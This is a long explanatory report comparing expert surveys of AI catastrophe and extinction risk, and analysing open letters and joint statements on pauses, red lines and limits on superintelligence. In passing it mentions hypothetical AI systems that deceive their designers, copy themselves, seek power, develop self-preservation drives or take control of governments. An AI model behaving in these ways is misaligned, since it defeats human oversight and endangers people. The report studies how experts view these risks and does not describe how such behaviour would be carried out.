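People are more likely to make a career of preventing a disaster if they already think it likely. The organisers acknowledged this when they published the results, and readers raised further concerns about who was polled. One argued that the guests came largely from a single school of thought and that the organisers had given them influential memos to read before polling them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Another reader noted that people who study the present harms of AI tend to call themselves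 AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. A third listed other schools that a balanced survey would need, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. Including some of these groups might lower the figure, but the campaigners might well raise it.

The attendees may still be right despite how they were selected, and they have probably thought about the question for longer than most AI authors. But their median can't independently confirm that the danger is large. It also covers more than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, adding that this might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

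### A mixed panel and 24 risks

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts from 37 countries to compare many different dangers (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers alongside the anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent colleagues, and repetition lets people correct an answer based on a misread definition. The method does not require agreement. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds.

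The 24 risks came from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 dangers described in earlier work. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

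"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things without a price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. A rater could have reached even the higher threshold by adding up five years of AI-assisted fraud, without expecting any deaths. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected between $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031, depending on how fast AI advances.

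The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. It gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, a category that covers AI systems able to do things such as deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. It gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, where people deliberately use AI to attack others.

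The experts then assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimates for five risks still exceeded 10%. These were 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for inequality and unemployment and for concentration of power. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. The researchers did not specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined strict laws and another better testing.

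The researchers warn against combining the 18 figures to infer that some catastrophe is highly likely. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If they all described the same disaster, it would be no higher than the largest single figure. The actual chance depends on how far the risks overlap, which nobody asked the experts to estimate. Some overlap is certain, since a bioweapon designed with AI belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

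The figures are also averages, so a few very worried experts can pull them up, and the panel probably included some. Some experts had volunteered through a public form, and all the experts rated the dangers in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both factors may have raised the estimates, and that their experts, unlike superforecasters, had no record of accurate predictions.

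### Why the figures do not share a scale

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
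| Delphi panel, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

If an AI system crashed the payment networks of several countries in 2029, costing $150 billion but killing nobody, the event would count as a catastrophe for the Delphi panel and a major harm event for LEAP, but it would not count for the tournament or the summit. If AI systems instead took permanent control of every government in 2090 and treated people well, the summit's attendees could count that as the outcome they feared. It would not be extinction under the tournament's rules, and it would happen 60 years after the Delphi panel's cutoff.

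These estimates cannot be converted into one another. Extinction is much less likely than a $100 billion loss over the same period, but the tournament allowed 70 more years for it to happen, which raises its probability. How much each difference matters depends on when a person expects the danger to arrive, which is one of the main things these groups disagree about.

Different definitions do not fully explain why the estimates differ. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, close to the one in California's law, is far lower than the Delphi panel's million, and their financial thresholds are the same. LEAP's experts gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for only one of its 24 risks, even though its threshold was mostly harder to meet and its deadline was earlier.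 Some of the difference may arise because the Delphi figure is a mean rather than a median and includes harms such as the collapse of democracy. The rest suggests that the Delphi panel was more worried than LEAP's experts.

News reports can lose these distinctions within a sentence. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that "could kill millions". Under the definition further down the article, financial losses or intangible harm would count even if nobody died.

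## What researchers name when asked an open question, and why they disagree

In the surveys described so far, the organisers named an outcome and asked how likely or how harmful it was. A team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of those who answered named existential risk.

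### Who took part

The UCL team started with 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on a preprint server, a website for papers that may not yet have been peer reviewed. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations, and 71% had PhDs. They named 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English, which may be one reason just 8% worked in China.

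There are three ways to work out the response rate:

| What counts as a response | People | Share of the 99,516 invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the questionnaire | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Completed it, gave consent and entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey. Grace gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the number of responses analysed. But her 15% for her own Expert Survey counts everyone who answered at least one question, so the closest UCL equivalent is 7.6%. By that measure, her response rate was about twice as high, though unlike the UCL team she paid participants. The gap would be slightly smaller if the UCL team had excluded dead email addresses, as Grace's team did.

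### How the team sorted the answers

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team first tried software that detects topics automatically, but it did not help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and sorted all the answers by hand. Some answers went into two or three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137%, even though the question asked for one thing.

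| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labour |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
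| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worry about AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning |

Existential risk came sixteenth in the full list, and more people worried about hype. The ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divided the subject. Karanam, the primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The published article gives no measure of how often coders agreed.

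The most important of these judgements was to count "alignment and control" separately from existential risk. An answer about rogue AI taking over counted as existential risk, while one about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions without knowing that it shares our interests counted as alignment and control. Karanam says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

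Existential risk and control together account for between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers. The lower figure assumes that every answer about existential risk was also about control, and the higher one, which would rank fourth, just ahead of jobs, assumes that no answer was about both. The true figure is probably closer to 7.4%, because overlap was small in the one case where the team published a combined figure. In that case, the separate figures for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. Adding disempowerment, "advanced AI" and unspecified worries about safety would bring the total for existential risk and control to 12% at most. Some of the added answers hardly belong there, such as one that called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting one".

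The malicious use category may also include some fears of catastrophe. Someone who feared a pandemic designed with AI would fit there, and Karanam notes that few people who wrote about misuse specified what kind they meant. The 3% therefore understates concern about catastrophe by an unknown amount. But however the answers are grouped, far more researchers wrote about what people do with AI than about losing control of it.

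### Why 3% and 5% can both be true

In the 2023 Expert Survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The UCL figure of 3% is a share of people, so it isn't a lower estimate of that probability.

The median probability that researchers give to extinction and the share who name it as their main worry can't be worked out from each other. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance that AI-made fakes will disrupt an election at 80%, all 100 might name misinformation as their main worry. The median probability of extinction would then be 5%, and the share most worried about it would be zero. If instead three researchers were certain that AI will kill everyone and the other 97 were certain it won't, the median would be zero, and 3% would be most worried about extinction.

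The two are still somewhat in tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. If researchers ranked their worries by expected harm, most of those who gave 5% should have written "extinction". Perhaps they didn't really mean 5%, since a figure people give only when asked may not play much part in their thinking. But people don't usually worry in proportion to expected harm. They also care about how soon something will happen, whether it is already happening, and whether they can do anything about it.

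The Delphi study of 24 AI risks shows this mismatch within a single panel. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to choose the three risks that most concerned them and to estimate each risk's severity. The experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of causing a catastrophe, yet only about a fifth of them put that risk in their top three. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity. The comparison is imperfect because experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

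The two surveys also suited their organisers' different purposes. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the Expert Survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They think AI safety research has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of immediate, unequally distributed ones, and they present their 3% as a corrective. An open question is better for finding out what is on researchers' minds, but it can't show how many think extinction is a real possibility, because anyone with a more pressing worry will write that down instead.

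### Mixed feelings, and comparisons with the public

The UCL respondents were both worried and hopeful about AI. Among them, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups were much closer on specific harms. From similar lists, both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also found that researchers think it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

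Bao's 2022 dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar mixture in a survey of scientists at US institutions. Bao wrote to 29,655 authors of AI papers, and 2,352 replied (8%). They rated how likely AI was to bring various benefits and harms, and Bao grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 41%, was "ambivalent", expecting both large benefits and large risks. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, a 2025 journal article by Bao and two co-authors gives almost the same figure for ambivalent scientists, compared with 21% of the public. The size of the other groups is less certain. Sceptics, who expected large risks and smaller benefits, made up 21% of scientists in the dissertation but 9.5% in the article.

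Scientists and the public rated the risks in Bao's survey similarly. On a scale from 1 to 7, scientists rated the likelihood that AI would give some people too much power at 5.2, and the public rated it at 5.1. But on whether AI would strengthen the US economy, scientists gave 5.2 and the public 3.7. These results are older than the article's date suggests. The public answered in early 2020 and the scientists in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT. None of the ten items mentioned extinction or loss of control, so Bao's ambivalent scientists may have been thinking only of social harms.

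The Pew Research Center also compared experts with the public in an April 2025 report. Its 1,013 experts lived in the United States and had presented or published work at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. They were more optimistic than the public, even about employment. Among the experts, 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. Both groups wanted more regulation. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that US adults see both risks and benefits, much as they did in 2022.

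The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received answers from 475 people, about a fifth of them students (AAAI 2025). Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Judging by the percentages reported for ethics and safety, about 160 people chose that topic. Of these, 75% named misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges, 59% named privacy and 49% named responsibility. Misinformation ranks high whether researchers choose from a list or write their own answer.

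### A tool or an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with nine statements, to try to learn why some researchers fear a catastrophe and others think the idea far-fetched. Most of the statements were common objections to worrying about AI, which Field had collected from earlier interviews with researchers.

Field found two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

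Field identified the clusters by looking for statements whose answers were correlated. This shows that certain opinions tend to go together, but not that experts fall into two separate camps. Many evidently held a mixture of views. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. An expert can consistently think that the risks are exaggerated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

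### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the safety terms better were more worried. Only 15% of people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

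Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. The survey is weak evidence for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

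The safety researchers in the sample probably account for part of the link. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and most likely chose that work because they were concerned. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. They made up about 9% of respondents. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven answered these questions, but that is enough to matter in a sample this small. Their average score on whether we can always turn AI off was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven were familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, which would narrow the gap with the other respondents but not close it.

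About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and non-response could also have created some of the link between scepticism and unfamiliarity with the safety literature. If sceptics who know that literature are especially likely to refuse such surveys, as Dietterich refused the Expert Survey, the sceptics who reply will be less informed than sceptics in general.

Field ran one direct test of whether information changes minds. Respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from four, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news story that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 per passage, so Field could have detected only a large change. Reading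 for a few minutes also doesn't give people the knowledge that comes from knowing a subject well.

Other studies give more reason to doubt that ignorance is the main explanation. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate barely changed their minds after hearing the arguments at length, though most of them were forecasters rather than AI researchers. In the much larger Expert Survey, researchers who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate as the whole group. Half of Field's own respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most of them barely knew the term for the theory behind it, so people can evidently arrive at the idea without reading the literature.

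### Other sources of disagreement

Expectations about how far AI will advance probably matter more. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting AGI does not always make people cautious. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of AAAI's respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds that view can accept the arguments that AGI would be dangerous and still have little reason to worry about today's research.

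Even researchers who agree about what is possible can disagree about the danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) covers interviews with 25 people about AI systems that take over AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most saw serious risks, but a group made up mostly of academics accepted the possibility and were not very concerned. Other evidence does not suggest that academics are generally less concerned than people in industry. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Karanam reports that similar shares of both groups named existential risk.

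Politics may also contribute to the disagreement. In Bao's survey, the sceptical group was more left-wing than the others and paid more attention to political news than the group that expected large benefits and small risks. These findings concern harms such as inequality and threats to personal liberty, so they may not apply to concern about extinction.

AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety also gives a historical explanation for the disagreement. AI researchers had made extravagant promises in earlier decades, and the field went through several "winters" when those promises failed. Many academics learned to avoid speculating about the future and left it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Some researchers who studied immediate harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, suspected companies of talking about extreme outcomes to distract from damage they were already doing. The chapter argues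 that the division between ethics and safety is misleading, since AI can be unsafe today and building a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be unethical. Of the people who answered AAAI's questions on the subject, 56% thought the two communities should coordinate more closely.

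## Open letters and joint statements, and how they are worded

People who sign an open letter publicly endorse words that somebody else wrote, whereas survey respondents give their own opinions, usually in private. The wording of a letter therefore largely determines who will sign it. Almost anyone can accept a vague text, but it commits them to very little, and a more precise text loses people who object to a detail. The number of signatures also doesn't show how common an opinion is, because nobody records how many people read the letter and chose not to sign.

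### Calls for research, 2015 and 2017

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, published an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories wrote that AI might help end disease and poverty, and asked for research on how to get such benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls", which they did not specify. Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind signed. So did Yann LeCun, who later rejected the warning about extinction, and Thomas Dietterich, who later declined to take the Expert Survey. The only request was for research, so sceptics had little to object to.

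The Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference the institute held in California in January 2017, are more explicit. One of the 23 principles calls for planning and mitigation of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve themselves recursively. The organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of the attendees supported, and the absence of deadlines probably made that level of support easier to reach.

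### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If companies didn't agree to it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared rules to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal trials.

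"Pause Giant AI Experiments" does not use the word "extinction". It gives its reasons as questions about whether to let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace people, and risk "loss of control of our civilization". Someone who cared only about jobs could sign alongside someone who feared an AI takeover, but it was unclear which of these problems a six-month pause would help with.

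The threshold was also hard to apply. The letter gave no measure of "powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4. Outsiders therefore could not have checked whether a rival's new model exceeded the threshold.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter at launch, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that some early signatures were false, because the letter had spread on social media before its planned release, and that not all the real signatories agreed with it completely.

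No pause followed the letter, which Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) describes as a call that Silicon Valley did not heed. Governments imposed no moratorium, and in July 2023 Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Some of the letter's smaller requests had more success. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models, though ChatGPT's success would probably have led them to do something similar anyway.

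Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). The open letter's call for everyone to pause together addressed this objection in advance, but the letter offered no way to bring that about apart from appealing to governments.

### The sentence on extinction, May 2023

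Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", along with other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble quoted by DW, the organisers wrote that it can be hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that they hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion.

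The sentence contains no probability, mechanism, policy or deadline, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign it. So can people who want to stop AI development and people who want a careful company to develop advanced AI first. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, although none of them is among the pause letter's prominent signatories. Signing did not oblige them to change anything at their companies.

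The signatories compared AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that governments already accept as their responsibility and have agencies and treaties to deal with. This meant they were asking for a kind of effort that has precedents. They compared the risks only as priorities and made no claim about their relative probabilities or death tolls. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the text they had signed, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The analogy is weaker as evidence than as a call for action, because epidemiologists can study past pandemics and physicists have measured nuclear explosions, but nobody has observed an AI disaster on that scale.

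Pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with the sentence. The results show what proportion agree, which a signature list cannot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the Harvard talk on AI risk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%.

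### Red lines, 2024 and 2025

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior scientists from China and Western countries meet and usually publish a joint statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing, encourages governments to enforce limits through domestic regulation and international cooperation. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese Turing Award winner Andrew Yao.

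The group warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks" and said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about its ability to do any of these. It also referred to nuclear war, but as a danger on which scientists and governments had worked together across the Cold War divide. At later meetings, including one in Shanghai in July 2025, the group again asked for international red lines.

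In September 2025 two civil society groups, CeSIA and The Future Society, presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) to the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They listed dangers including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, the manipulation of children and growing difficulty in keeping meaningful human control, but did not mention extinction.

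The Global Call's organisers gave examples of possible red lines. Some would restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch. Others would restrict the systems themselves, for instance by banning any that operators could not shut down immediately after losing control. The campaign does not endorse any particular line and left the limits to later talks, whereas the scientists in Beijing had committed themselves to five limits. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the Global Call.

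With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have reached no such agreement. The campaign's own timetable was more modest than its demand, envisaging either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them by the end of 2026. The organisers have held six workshops in five countries, and report that participants kept raising the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety. This suggests some agreement on the topics, at least among people willing to attend, but not yet on what the limits should be.

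Six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised shutdown switches and outside testing. But Stanciuc notes that the call sets no shared risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Governments have made even less progress on autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Three days later, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Even if countries meet that timeline, the framework could arrive almost a year after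 the campaign's deadline.

The campaigners argue that red lines are feasible because even rival states want to avoid disasters that cross borders. The Geneva talks are evidence against this, though perhaps only for weapons, which armies want to keep. Most governments would give up much less by banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission, so they might accept such a ban sooner.

### A prohibition with two conditions, October 2025

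The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence is almost as short as the sentence on extinction, but its demand goes much further than the pause letter's. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the October 2025 launch, includes the full text. In 30 words, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

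The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. AI researchers disagree so widely about the future that they may never reach a near-unanimous verdict, and the prohibition would then be permanent. A narrower panel of specialists could reach a verdict sooner, but the choice of specialists might determine the verdict. LeCun and Hinton, for example, have equally strong scientific credentials but would choose very different panels. The word "will" makes the condition even harder to meet, because scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that the companies or governments building the system would use it.

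The second condition does not specify which public has to agree, or how. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. These respondents were endorsing the first condition, so many of them might drop their opposition once it was met. The poll did not measure opinion in China or India, where people would face the same risks. Only 5% of Americans supported the current course of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this counts everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race.

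Signatories describe the demand differently. Tegmark said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's description fits the first condition, on safety, but leaves out the second, on public support. Under the second condition, a system that everyone agreed was safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it.

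Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the statement does not explain how to carry out a moratorium, and that carrying one out would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter summarises this exchange.

The short text leaves out many details, which have since begun to appear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors would monitor AI chips, and countries would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems. But training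 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow, so the treaty would prohibit training new models of a size that companies already sell. Some signatories who wanted to stop only superintelligence might not accept that.

Under this proposal, an executive council would govern the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. The council would judge whether the statement's conditions had been met, although "public buy-in" suggests that the public should decide. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

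### From superintelligence to self-improvement, 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, is a long list of principles. Its preamble, as reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, describes a "race to replace" people as creators, companions and workers. The section on human control repeats the prohibition on superintelligence, except that scientists now have to agree that it "can" be done safely, where the 2025 text had "will". A successful demonstration in one laboratory might satisfy the new wording, even if other developers were likely to cut corners.

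The same section says that nobody should design AI systems so that they can "autonomously self-improve". The Asilomar principles would have allowed such systems under strict controls. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) took a middle position and asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Its organisers, who again included CeSIA and The Future Society, released it days after national leaders called for human control of frontier AI. They praised that call and urged more governments to join it.

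This statement concerns a process already under way in companies, so it has to say where acceptable automation ends. The organisers complain that companies set their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold, with independent verification. They also ask for an authority that can enforce rules, auditors who are allowed to publish their findings, and international plans for shutting systems down in a crisis. By 28 September only 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, perhaps because the text is so specific.

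*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) gave the Future of Life Institute's own response to the leaders. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, wanted countries to press companies to limit AI self-improvement immediately. He also asked them to invest in technology for verifying how AI chips are used, so that China and the United States could one day check each other's compliance with a deal.

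Extinction is the stated reason for the request only in the May 2023 sentence:

| Text | Danger named | What the signatories ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | More research |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Catastrophic or existential risks, among others | Planning, mitigation and strict controls |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control of civilisation | A pause of at least six months |
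| Sentence on extinction, May 2023 | Extinction | A global priority |
| IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic or existential risks | Five specific red lines |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Pandemics, unemployment, weaker human control and others | An agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None in the statement itself | A prohibition with two conditions |
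| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Replacement of people, concentration of power | The same prohibition and many other rules |
| Statement on self-improvement, September 2026 | Loss of control, "systemic risks" | A limit until it is safe |

### Who signs

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety relied on its signatories' expertise, introducing them as the heads of top AI labs, writers of standard textbooks and winners of the Turing Award. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute put more weight on political breadth. The signatories of its superintelligence statement include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. They also include two evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the support of organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers,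 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

A broad coalition is more useful for passing laws, but signatures from people without relevant expertise, such as a prince, are not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. The 2025 list passed 50,000 names within weeks, and the Center for AI Safety takes its breadth as a sign that opinions are changing. The breadth could equally be the result of organisers looking for supporters in more places. Academic surveys have found that US adults' views of AI were much the same in 2026 as in 2022. The lists are also not independent of one another, since Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter, the sentence on extinction, the Global Call and the superintelligence statement.

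Fewer heads of the leading AI companies signed as the statements demanded more. Hardin's press release names none of them. Some senior staff at these companies had signed the Global Call a month earlier, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Global Call asked governments for limits without specifying them, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence would stop something the signatories' employers are trying to build.

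By November 2026, a joint statement was targeting Anthropic, whose head had signed one in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised the statement, which urged people to curb the company's political influence. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longstanding critic of predictions of AI doom, and co-founders of two other AI companies, xAI and Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said most experts believe that allowing AI to improve itself autonomously would cause humanity to lose control and threaten billions of lives. Published surveys show widespread concern among researchers, but they don't show that a majority holds so strong a view.

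### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known early version of this objection came from four researchers whose work the pause letter cited as evidence of the risks of AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that appears in the letter's first footnote. In a reply published on 31 March 2023, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

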